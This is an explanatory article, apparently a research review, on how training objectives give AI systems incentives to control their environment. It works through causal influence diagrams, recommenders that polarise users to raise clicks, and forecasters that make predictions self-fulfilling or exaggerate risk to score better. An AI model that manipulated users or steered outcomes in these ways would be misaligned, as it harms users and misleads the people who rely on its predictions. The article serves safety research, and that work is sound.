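# Instrumental control incentives in AI training: analysis with causal influence diagrams

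## The question and the tools it needs

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to raise a score. The rule that assigns the score is called the training objective. Some objectives make it useful for the system to control something in its environment, such as a user's mood or the device that computes the score. Researchers call this an instrumental control incentive because the control is a means to a higher score. Since 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and elsewhere have used causal influence diagrams to study which objectives create such incentives and whether anyone can prove that a particular objective does not. These diagrams are graphs of what a system decides, what its objective scores, and what lies between the two.

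Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a content recommender that picks posts for a user and is scored on the user's clicks. Its designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable. But posts can change the user's opinions, which affect clicks, and every click counts equally towards the score regardless of its cause. A recommender that stirs up strong emotions might therefore score higher than one that leaves its users unchanged.

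Whether this can happen depends on how posts, opinions and clicks affect one another and on what the designers chose to count. We can analyze both before training starts if we have a precise way to write down causes and choices.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. An arrow from A to B means that A influences B for at least one fixed setting of the other variables, as Hammond, Everitt and colleagues explain in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*. This research adopts the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation. In one of his stock examples, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, which can prompt a call from the security company. Disconnecting the alarm affects whether the company calls, but not whether a burglary happens.

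Missing arrows matter more than drawn ones, because an arrow only allows for an influence, while having no path from X to Y rules one out. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires a path from X to Y if and only if an outside change to X could affect Y. Every proof that an objective gives no incentive to control something depends on a path being absent, so one forgotten arrow can invalidate it.

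The outside change is an intervention, written do(X = x), which sets X to the value x regardless of what would normally determine it. This differs from observing that X equals x, as an example from Hammond and colleagues shows. A sprinkler is on with probability 30%. The grass is certain to turn green if the sprinkler is on, and has a 30% chance of doing so if it is off, so the grass is green with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Someone who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to 0.3 / 0.51, or about 59%. Someone who paints the grass green learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 30%. Observing a variable can give evidence about its causes as well as its effects, but setting it can influence only its effects. Predicting what the paint would do therefore requires the graph, because a table of how often the sprinkler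 and green grass occur together doesn't show which one influences the other.

Some variables have no obvious "set" operation. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), the paper that started this line of work, cites an old objection by David Heckerman and Ross Shachter, who asked what it means to intervene on someone's sex. A user's opinion poses a milder version of this problem. Argument, flattery and fatigue can all shift an opinion, perhaps with different effects on clicks, but a graph with a single "opinion" node doesn't distinguish between them.

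### Structural causal models

We can use interventions to answer questions about what would happen if someone acted. It is harder to answer questions about what would have happened in a particular case. For example, suppose the sprinkler was on and the grass is green. Would the grass have been green with the sprinkler off? To answer this, we have to hold everything else about that day fixed.

A structural causal model makes this possible by putting all the randomness in noise terms outside the graph. Each variable in the graph is a deterministic function of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and a noise term that stands for whatever the model leaves out. The noise terms follow a probability distribution and are independent of one another. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the noise terms unchanged. A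 subscript marks a variable's value under an intervention, so O_d is the opinion the user would hold if the recommender had shown post d.

In the garden, suppose rain is the outside factor, with a probability of 30%. The sprinkler is on exactly when it does not rain, and the grass turns green if it gets water from either source. Once we see the sprinkler on, the probability of rain drops to zero. We then keep the weather dry, switch the sprinkler off, and recompute the result from the functions. The grass gets no water, so it would not have been green.

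This approach requires assuming exact functions, which Hammond and colleagues concede are often hard to determine in practice. Incentive analysis needs them because a control incentive is a claim about a hypothetical case. It compares the clicks the recommender gets with the clicks it would get if a different post had influenced the user's opinion and everything else had stayed the same.

Much of the analysis needs only the graph. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the graph encodes assumptions about a structural model whose details the learner usually does not have, and that many different models fit the same graph. A conclusion that follows from the graph alone holds for every model that fits the graph. Such a conclusion cannot depend on numbers, so Everitt and Carey's group warn that their results will not help in comparing the strength of two incentives.

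### Decisions, utilities and policies

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. A decision node is a variable the system chooses, and a utility node is a variable that its objective scores. The remaining nodes, called chance nodes or structure nodes depending on the paper, describe the rest of the environment. Arrows into a decision show what the system observes when it chooses. Authors usually draw decisions as squares or rectangles, utilities as diamonds, and the arrows into decisions as dotted or dashed lines.

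For the recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. Between them sits the user's opinion after reading. Upstream are the user's original opinions and the system's model of those opinions, and only the model has an arrow into the decision, since the recommender cannot look into anyone's head. Posts reach clicks by two routes:

- posts → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks

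The designers want the first route and worry about the second.

Every node except the decision comes with a function. The system supplies the decision's function, called its policy π, which maps what it observes (plus a random element, if it randomises) to a choice. With π, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and one can compute the expected utility, E_π[U], where U is the sum of all the utility nodes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

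As an example with invented numbers, suppose the recommender chooses between a political and an apolitical post. The political post leaves the user agitated with probability 0.6, the apolitical one with probability 0.1. An agitated user clicks with probability 0.8 and a calm user with probability 0.4, whichever post is shown. Expected clicks are then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 for the political post and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44 for the apolitical one. The optimal policy always shows the political post, whose advantage of 0.20 clicks comes entirely from its effect on the user's state of mind.

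Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that their implicit assumption of perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic. They defend it by arguing that increasingly capable systems approach rational behaviour as a limit, so such behaviour gives a clue to what a system strives towards.

### From decision analysis to trained systems

Influence diagrams began as an aid for people. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2006), analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected, because there were too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree. Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed the method, and their *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005) dates the invention to the mid-1970s. Their original paper circulated as a technical report in 1981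 but did not appear in a journal until 2005, when Horvitz introduced the reprint in *From the Guest Editor*. Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) had by then provided an algorithm that finds the optimal policy directly from a diagram. Still, Pearl's *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005) judged that the diagrams had only mildly influenced automated reasoning. Pearl blamed their lack of formal underpinning and noted that research had moved to Bayesian networks, which are graphs of probabilistic dependence.

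The 2019 work required every arrow in the diagrams to be causal in Pearl's sense, which older diagrams had not. Earlier work had mostly used the diagrams to find out which observations a decision-maker could ignore, so as to compute the best decision faster. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues used the same graphs to study a decision-maker's incentives. Two years later, Everitt, Carey and colleagues described this as inverting the perspective, because a tool for helping people decide was now being used to predict how machine learning systems behave.

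Causal influence diagrams are in one way better suited to trained systems than to people, because developers write their system's objective and know what information they feed it. An outsider may never learn what a university admissions office is trying to achieve. The notation is still in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses it to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

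### What each kind of training scores, and when

The recommender's developers could train it in several ways, and the diagrams differ because the score attaches to different things at different times.

In supervised learning, the system answers a question and the developers score the answer against a label. The recommender would guess from old logs whether a user clicked on a post. The log entry already exists when the recommender guesses, so Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw no arrow from answer to label.

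Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to imitate a demonstrator. The label is an action the demonstrator took, such as a human editor's choice of post, and the score measures how well the system predicts that action. The score does not depend on the consequences of the editor's choice.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes lets the system act and scores the results. In the standard formal setting, a Markov decision process, the current state of the environment and the system's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state yields a reward, and the objective is the sum of the rewards over all steps. A recommender trained this way would be scored on live clicks over several weeks, including Friday's clicks from a user whose opinions it changed on Monday.

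In training on approval, an overseer rates each action before seeing its consequences. For example, an editor would grade each proposed post before any user read it. The closest match in the 2019 comparison by Everitt, Kumar and colleagues is AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's "act-based agent", to which they assign the same causal structure as supervised learning.

The timing of rewards alone can change what a system learns. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the experimenters trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, from rewards only. When the reward depended on the final outcome, the transformers behaved most like an optimal long-range planner. Under a myopic objective, which scores each step without crediting it for later rewards, they behaved most like a rule that weighs only the value of the next piece of information. As the experimenters credited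 each step for more of the later rewards, the trained policies shifted from the short-sighted rule towards the planner. The tasks involved gathering information, not manipulating anyone, so the result bears only on the general point about timing.

### Incentives, learned goals and side effects

In this research, an incentive is a property of an objective and an environment together. It is a fact about optimal policies, and researchers can establish it without examining any network. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, find incentives appealing because they help predict behaviour without a full understanding of a system's internal workings. They also acknowledge that other factors shape behaviour, including limits on computation and the choice of learning algorithm.

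A trained network's goal can differ from the objective it was trained on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video-game agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin, but which learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin had usually been. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call an agent's utility "a kind of fiction" for a related reason. A system with frozen parameters may receive no reward after training, so the diagram predicts its behaviour only if it keeps acting as though it did. Finding out whether a given network does this requires experiments.

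A side effect is an influence that contributes nothing to the objective, even if every optimal policy produces it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. Exercise improves fitness and also dirties gym clothes, but dirtying the clothes by other means would not make the user fitter, so the system has no incentive to control them. Similarly, a recommender might make its users lose sleep. If sleep has no effect on clicks, the lost sleep is a side effect, and the objective gives no incentive to control it. If tired users click more, the diagram needs an arrow from sleep to clicks, and keeping people awake becomes a possible way to raise the score.

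## The graphical test for a control incentive

Whether a recommender has an incentive to control its users' sleep depends on whether posts affect sleep and whether sleep affects clicks. The first formal test, from 2019, checked only the second condition. It grew out of the value of control, an idea in decision analysis.

### Value of control

Imagine a wizard who offers to set some uncertain variable in whatever way suits a decision-maker best. The value of control is the most the decision-maker should pay for this service, in a description that Everitt, Ortega and colleagues take from earlier decision analysts. In symbols, a variable X has positive value of control if

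max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g]

The left side is the highest expected utility the system can reach by choosing its policy π. The right side is the highest it can reach when it also chooses g, a function that replaces the one that normally determines X. The new function may use the same inputs as the old one, so it doesn't have to hold X constant. Suppose the system that recommends calorie intake bases its advice on a step count. Forcing the counter to show a fixed number wouldn't help, but making it more accurate would improve the advice.

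Everitt, Ortega and colleagues called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive" and proved a graphical test for it. The test first deletes every arrow into the decision that comes from an observation an optimal policy can ignore. X can then have a positive value of control if and only if a directed path still leads from X to a utility node. Suppose the calorie system also sees an estimate of walking distance, computed only from the step count. The estimate adds no information to the step count, so the test deletes its arrow into the recommendation. No path then leads from the estimate to fitness, so controlling the estimate has no value. The step count keeps its arrow, so it still has a path to fitness through the recommendation.

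This test is too broad to predict what a system will do. In the recommender's diagram, it flags the opinions that users held before they saw any posts. Those opinions affect clicks, so the recommender could gain if someone changed them, but its posts cannot. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a chess program. Under the 2019 definition, the program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could achieve this.

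The 2019 paper had already conceded the point, remarking that we may wish gravity were weaker but can't do much about it. It defended value of control on the grounds that diagrams only approximate reality. For example, certain sequences of moves in a Super Mario game make the console run arbitrary code, and few people would include that route in a diagram of the game. Value of control can therefore help developers decide which variables to protect in case their diagram is missing an arrow. To predict behaviour within the diagram, we also need to know whether the decision can influence the variable.

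### The definition

Everitt, Carey and colleagues combined the two conditions in 2021 under the name "instrumental control incentive", refining the 2020 paper's "control incentive". Their definition compares the system's score with the score it would get if its decision had affected X differently and everything else about the decision had stayed the same.

We can see how this works by giving the recommender some invented click rates. It chooses between a calm post and a political post for a user who starts out neutral. A calm post leaves the user neutral, and a political post polarises them. The probability of a click depends on both the post and the user's opinion after reading:

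| Post | Neutral user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Political | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A calm post therefore earns 0.5 clicks on average and a political post earns 0.8, so the only optimal policy is always to show the political post. To find out how much of its score depends on changing the user's opinion, we do the following:

1. Run the model under the optimal policy. The post is political, the user becomes polarised, and expected clicks are 0.8.
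2. Run it again with the same noise, but set the post to calm. The user stays neutral. This is O_calm, the opinion the user would have held after a calm post.
3. Go back to the first run and keep the political post, but overwrite the user's opinion with the one from the second run. A neutral user clicks on a political post with probability 0.4.

The result of the third step is a nested counterfactual, written U_{O_calm}. It is nested because the value we give to opinion is itself the answer to a hypothetical question. Combining the post from one run with the opinion from another isolates the effect that reaches clicks through opinion, although no user would ever be in this situation. Carey and colleagues illustrate the same operation with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. This could affect test results directly, because students can watch the recording, and indirectly,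 because fewer of them attend. The nested counterfactual is the test result if the lecture stayed offline but attendance fell as though it were online.

In general, there is an instrumental control incentive on X, in a situation where the system observes pa^D, if for all optimal policies π*

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa^D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa^D]

Here d is some alternative decision, and pa^D stands for the values of the decision's parents, which are all the information the system has when it chooses. Our recommender has no inputs that vary, so we can ignore pa^D. Since 0.4 ≠ 0.8, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

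Statisticians call the difference between the two sides a natural indirect effect, and they use it to measure how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the recommender example, the political post has an advantage of 0.3 only because it changes the user's opinion. If opinion stayed neutral, switching from the calm post to the political one would lower clicks from 0.5 to 0.4. Polarising the user then raises them from 0.4 to 0.8.

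The definition requires a difference under all optimal policies because a system that can get the top score without using X does not need to control it. Suppose polarised users clicked on political posts with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8. Both posts would then score 0.5, and always showing the calm post would be an optimal policy. Under that policy, changing the user's opinion has no effect on clicks, so there is no control incentive.

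In the original example, the wizard would not help the recommender. Setting the user's opinion directly would get it at most 0.8, which it already gets by showing political posts. So a particular model can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable whose value of control is zero, because the system can already influence the variable enough to get the best result. Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe their concept as a refinement of value of control. This is true of diagrams, since any diagram that allows an instrumental control incentive on X also allows a positive value of control for X.

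### The theorem and its proof

Checking the definition directly requires knowing every function in the model, which developers rarely do. The main theorem provides a test that uses only the diagram's arrows. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to X and on to a utility node. "Admits" means at least one model with those arrows has the incentive.

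In the recommender's diagram, the only variables on such a path, apart from the decision, are clicks and the user's influenced opinions. The user's original opinions affect clicks but are not downstream of posts, so the test no longer flags them.

Soundness, the first of the theorem's two halves, means that if there is no such path, there is no incentive. The proof starts from the fact that if the path is missing, there is either no path from the decision to X or no path from X to a utility node, because two such paths would join at X.

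- Suppose no path leads from the decision to X. Changing the decision then can't change X, so X_d equals X for every setting of the noise. Overwriting X with X_d replaces it with the value it already had.
- Suppose no path leads from X to any utility node. Then we can overwrite X with any value we like, and the utility stays the same.

In both cases, U_{X_d} equals U for every setting of the noise, so the two expectations are equal and there is no instrumental control incentive on X.

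This argument works for any policy, not just an optimal one, so it does not depend on the assumption of perfect rationality, which makes many predictions in this field doubtful. If the path is missing, the decision's effect on X does not change the score, even in a half-trained or badly trained system.

The proof also shows why we can skip the first step of the 2019 test, which deletes arrows from useless observations. That step dealt with variables that might raise the score by changing what the system sees before it decides. A variable downstream of the only decision can't change what the system sees before making it.

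The test is also complete, meaning that whenever a graph has a path from the decision through X to the utility, some model with that graph has the incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove this by building one. They let the decision be 0 or 1, make every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If we overwrite X with the value it would have had under decision 0, the rest of the path copies that 0 and the utility falls to 0. The utility therefore depends on the decision's effect on X, so the incentive exists.

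### What a path does and doesn't show

If the path is missing, the theorem rules out the incentive in every model with those arrows, whatever the click rates. When there is a path, the theorem shows only that at least one model with those arrows has the incentive, and that model may be very different from the system we care about.

For example, suppose calm posts earned clicks with probability 0.9 from neutral and polarised users alike. The diagram would be the same, including the path through opinion. But the optimal policy would now be to show calm posts, which do equally well whatever the user thinks, so there would be no incentive to control opinion. By completeness, no other test based on the arrows alone could have ruled this case out, because the same arrows fit the original example, in which the incentive is real.

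Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had listed this tendency to overestimate incentives among the limitations of their 2019 test. They thought it might matter little in practice, and suggested that a 1995 result by Meek could probably be adapted to incentives. Meek had shown that variables which a graph allows to be dependent are dependent under almost all probability distributions.

Even if that is right, an incentive can be present and make almost no difference. If we change the last example so that calm posts earn 0.90 expected clicks from neutral users and 0.91 from polarised ones, the optimal policy is still to show calm posts, which leave users neutral. Overwriting the user's opinion with the one a political post would have produced raises expected clicks from 0.90 to 0.91, a difference of 0.01 compared with 0.4 in the original example. The two sides of the definition differ, so there is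 an instrumental control incentive. The optimal policy still polarises nobody, because the only post that polarises users loses more clicks than it gains. The diagram is the same in both examples, so we need the click rates to measure the strength of the incentive.

The size of the effect can also depend on how finely we divide the variables. Suppose political posts make users both angry and anxious, and either feeling is enough to raise the click rate from 0.4 to 0.8. Overwriting either feeling alone leaves the rate at 0.8, so neither variable has an instrumental control incentive by itself, but overwriting both lowers the rate to 0.4. Carey (2024) solves this problem in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, by extending the definition to sets of variables. A diagram admits an incentive on a set exactly when a path from the decision to a utility node passes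 through at least one member of the set.

Developers also need to know which arrows belong in the diagram, and ordinary data might not reveal them. In the original example, everyone who reads a political post becomes polarised, so the logs contain no neutral user reading one. An analyst could leave out the arrow from opinion to clicks, assign click rates of 0.5 to calm posts and 0.8 to political ones, and fit the logs perfectly. The test would then find no incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues give a pair of diagrams that imply the same joint distribution under every policy, though only one represents the incentives correctly. To find out which is right, someone would have to change users' opinions by some means other than the posts, or know enough about people to rule one diagram out.

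### Changing what the recommender is scored on

To remove the incentive, the developers have to break the path from posts through opinion to clicks. They can't stop posts from influencing people, but they can change what they count.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose training a separate model of the user's preferences and scoring the recommender on the clicks that model predicts. The model represents the user's original opinions, and the developers freeze it so that later changes in the user don't alter its predictions. The score now depends on the post and the original opinions. Posts still affect the user's later opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the score.

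The relevant column of our click-rate table is now the one for a neutral user, where the calm post scores 0.5 and the political post 0.4, so the optimal policy switches to calm posts. No path runs through influenced opinions any more, so by the theorem the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them, whatever the click rates. It still has one on predicted clicks, and therefore an incentive to show people posts they like. Real clicks drop from 0.8 to 0.5 per post.

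The repair works only if the preference model predicts what the original user would do. Suppose the developers train it on logs from people polarised by earlier political posts. It will then predict 0.8 clicks for a political post. A recommender scored on those predictions will show political posts and polarise its users, even though the diagram has no path through their opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest a preference model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained by showing each user a single post. They conclude more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

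Carey's thesis describes a variant in which the score is the number of clicks the user would give after seeing inert posts, which don't change anyone's preferences. This states the aim more exactly, but nobody can observe those clicks, because real users have seen real posts. Developers would have to infer them from gradual shifts in users' behaviour, using further assumptions. Both versions are path-specific objectives, which count only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths.

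A frozen prediction can also hide an incentive inside a system that nobody has redesigned. Carey credits the example to Paul Christiano. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the system learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in each state, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Carey draws this in two ways:

- The system's decision is scored on the actual reward. The next state of the environment lies on the path from the decision to the reward, so the diagram admits an incentive to control it.
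- The decision-maker is only the last step, which picks the action with the highest estimate. The estimate depends on the current state and the action, so nothing leads from the next state to the score, and the test finds no incentive.

The physical system and its effect on the next state are the same in both cases. The second diagram treats this effect as a side effect, but it may still be finely tuned to the reward, because the learned estimate already includes whatever the system gains by changing the state. A proof that there is no incentive therefore applies to a particular way of drawing the decision-maker, and Carey thinks more research is needed on how to choose one.

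### Several decisions

The theorem covers a single decision, but a recommender makes many. One solution is to treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision. Everitt, Carey and colleagues consider this adequate for a Markov decision process. Another is to pick one decision and fix the policy for the rest. The other decisions then become ordinary variables with known functions, and the test applies.

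Suppose the recommender shows one post on Monday and another on Friday, with the same click rates as in the table, and a polarised user stays polarised unless something changes their mind. To analyse Monday's decision, we fix Friday's policy, which is to show a political post if the user is polarised and a calm one otherwise. Fixing the policy turns what the system observes on Friday into an ordinary cause of what it shows. Monday's post can now affect Friday's clicks through the user's opinion in two ways, by changing how the user responds to a post and by changing which post they get.

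Showing a political post on Monday earns 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 clicks over the two days, while a calm post earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. If we keep Monday's political post but overwrite the resulting opinion with "neutral", Monday's clicks fall to 0.4. The user then gets a calm post on Friday, which earns 0.5, so the total is 0.9. The effect through opinion is therefore 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7.

Now suppose the fixed policy for Friday is always to show a political post. The best total is again 1.6. But if we overwrite Monday's opinion with "neutral", Friday's post polarises the user anyway and earns 0.8, so the total falls only to 1.2, an effect of 0.4. Both Friday policies belong to an optimal plan for the two days, but the size of the effect depends on which one we fix.

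In other cases, whether there is an incentive depends on the earlier or later policy. Carey's example is a lock with two dials that opens only when both are set to 9. The system has an incentive to control the second dial if it sets the first to 9, but not if it sets the first to 8, because then nothing it does with the second can open the lock.

Carey's thesis defines incentives for settings with several decisions, which the 2019 paper had left to a planned second part. He distinguishes four versions of an incentive at a given decision, depending on whether it is present under all optimal policies for the whole system, at least one optimal policy, all policies, or at least one policy. In the lock example, there is an incentive on the second dial under all optimal policies, since these all set the first dial to 9, but not under all policies.

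Carey proves that the graphical test can rule out all four versions at once. To check Monday's decision, we replace every other decision with a chance node and look for a path from Monday's post through X to any utility node. If there is no such path, Monday's decision has no instrumental control incentive on X, whatever the system does on the other days. If there is one, some model combined with some policy for the other days produces the incentive. This result is weaker than the one for a single decision, because that policy might be one that no competent system would follow.

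## Supervised learning and prediction

Suppose a regulator wants a system that forecasts whether banks will fail. Its developers train it on old records, each containing a description of a bank and a label for whether it failed within a year. The system takes the description as input and outputs a probability of failure.

In the diagram, the description is the question and the answer is the decision. Two routes lead to the score:

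- question → answer → score
- question → label → score

The outcome is recorded before the system answers, as in the recommender's old logs, so the diagram has no arrow from the answer to the label. The score is then the only variable downstream of the decision. By the theorem, the objective gives no instrumental control incentive on the label, the bank or anything else in the world. The system can improve its score only by predicting better. Behavioural cloning has the same diagram.

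After training, the regulator might publish the forecasts, and depositors who read that a bank is in danger might withdraw their money, so the forecast would influence the outcome. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues claim that the system would still act as if its forecasts had no effect on the label. It never had anything to gain from influencing banks during training, so it learned only what the descriptions reveal about them. If a forecast of 0.2 frightened some depositors, the bank might turn out to be riskier than the system predicted, but the system would not have chosen 0.2 in order to frighten them.

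This claim depends on the labels being independent of the answers, which developers can check by looking at when and how they collected the labels. It also depends on the network continuing to act as it did in training.

### When a forecast influences the outcome

Developers often keep training a system on new data. If the regulator publishes the system's answer, waits a year and uses the outcome as a label, the label depends on the answer. The diagram gains the path answer → bank's fate → score, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the bank's fate. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's stock will be worthless in a week. This prediction can be self-fulfilling, since the company may go bankrupt because people believe the prediction, and the system then gets full reward for accuracy.

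To put invented numbers on this, suppose a bank fails with probability 0.2 if the system forecasts 0.2, and with probability 0.95 if it forecasts 0.95. Both forecasts are accurate once published. The developers score them by squared error, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. Lower is better. If a forecast p matches the true probability, its expected error is

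p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The expected squared error is 0.16 for a forecast of 0.2 and 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.95. The system does better by forecasting failure, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than a less certain one.

We can confirm the incentive with the nested counterfactual, which keeps the forecast at 0.95 but replaces the bank's outcome with what it would have been after a forecast of 0.2. The expected error rises from 0.0475 to 0.2 × 0.05² + 0.8 × 0.95² = 0.7225, so nearly all of the forecast's success comes from its effect on the bank.

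The objective rewards predictable outcomes, whether those outcomes are failures or successes. If a reassuring forecast of 0.02 cut the probability of failure to 0.02, its expected error would be 0.0196, and the system would do best by giving everyone that forecast.

So far the system has only chosen between accurate forecasts, but an inaccurate one can score even better. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it forecasts p, the probability of a run is

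f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast matches the resulting probability at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, which are called fixed points. Under squared error, these three forecasts have expected errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But if the AI forecasts a run with certainty, the probability of a run is 0.946 and the expected error is 0.054. This forecast exaggerates the risk, but it also makes the outcome more predictable by making a run more likely, which reduces the expected error by more than the exaggeration adds.

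Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who can't influence the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every such rule can fail when forecasts influence outcomes. If the response f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, a best-scoring forecast that assigns every outcome a nonzero probability almost never matches the probabilities it brings about. In their simulations of 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.100 from the true distribution.

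Changing the scoring rule helps only in part. For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the error as small as we like, provided we know a limit on how strongly outcomes respond to forecasts. These rules have to weight accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained with them may predict badly where accuracy has little weight. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even a rule that ensures nearly accurate forecasts rewards the system for choosing one fixed point over another. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model of yes-or-no forecasts that includes audits of the forecaster.

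### What the gradient leaves out

These results concern the best-scoring forecasts, which training may never find. Most supervised learning uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the system's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss (the error score). Whether training leads to those forecasts depends on which derivative the developers compute.

Let loss(p, y) be the loss for forecast p and outcome y, and let f(p) be the probability that the bank fails after forecast p. The expected loss is

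L(p) = f(p) loss(p, 1) + (1 − f(p)) loss(p, 0)

Since p appears both in the losses and in the probabilities, the product rule gives two terms:

1. f(p) loss′(p, 1) + (1 − f(p)) loss′(p, 0), where the prime means the derivative with respect to p. This is the effect of moving the forecast while the probability of failure stays fixed.
2. f′(p) [loss(p, 1) − loss(p, 0)]. This is the effect of making failure more or less likely.

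Training on recorded labels uses only the first term. The system publishes a forecast, and a year later the developers record the outcome as 0 or 1. They then differentiate the loss with respect to the forecast, treating the recorded outcome as a constant. The record doesn't show what would have happened after a slightly different forecast, so the calculation can't include f′(p).

For squared error, the first term is 2(p − f(p)) and the second is f′(p)(1 − 2p). Gradient descent on the first term alone stops only at a fixed point, where p = f(p). In the bank-run example, the forecast moves to 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and to 0.9 if it starts above 0.6. At 0.9 the first term is zero, but the omitted second term is 0.64 × (−0.8) = −0.512. If the developers included it, training would push the forecast up towards 1, where the score is best.

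A system that settles at 0.9 still causes many bank runs, but it got there because it started above 0.6, not because runs improved its score. The causal diagram correctly shows that the objective rewards influence over the bank, but this training method does not respond to that incentive. A diagram without an arrow from answer to outcome is therefore better for predicting what the system learns.

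Other training methods restore the missing term. In a policy-gradient method, the system tries different forecasts at random, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. If forecasting disaster leads to better scores, the system will forecast disaster more often, even if nobody computes f′(p). Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the same happens in Q-learning. Selecting among trained models by their results can also restore the term.

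### Stable and optimal predictors

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study the same problem for models that developers retrain repeatedly. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on those data:

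PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)}[loss(Z; θ)]

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. A performatively optimal model minimises this risk, taking both effects into account. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable and an optimal model with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is how strongly X predicts heads without the model's influence and ε is the strength of that influence. θ is μ/(1 − ε) for the stable model and μ/(1 − 2ε) for the optimal model.

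Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. When X is +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 0.83, although the true probability is only 0.77. Its expected squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

Repeated retraining leads to the stable model. If we start at θ = 0, successive rounds give 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this whenever the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is sufficiently well behaved. Otherwise, retraining can fail to converge. In one of their examples, any prediction of at least 1/2 makes the outcome 0 and any lower prediction makes it 1, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0.

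They also prove, under similar conditions, that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to the strength of the influence. If forecasts barely affect the world, it makes little difference whether training finds a stable model or an optimal one. With stronger influence, a stable model can be very bad even by the developers' own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable models converge to the one with the highest performative risk.

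The better kind of model depends on what its users want. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers look for algorithms whose models do well on the data they induce. A lender that only wants accurate predictions might therefore prefer an optimal model. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that fixed points are safer for a powerful forecaster. Fixed points give people accurate information, and if several exist, the one that training reaches depends on where training started, not on which has the best score.

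A good track record doesn't show whether a system is steering events. If nine in ten banks given a 0.9 chance of failure do fail, the forecasts look skilled, even if the banks would have been safe without them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape outcomes and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true ones. A regulator would have to withhold some forecasts and compare the outcomes to find out what the forecasts caused.

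### Counterfactual oracles

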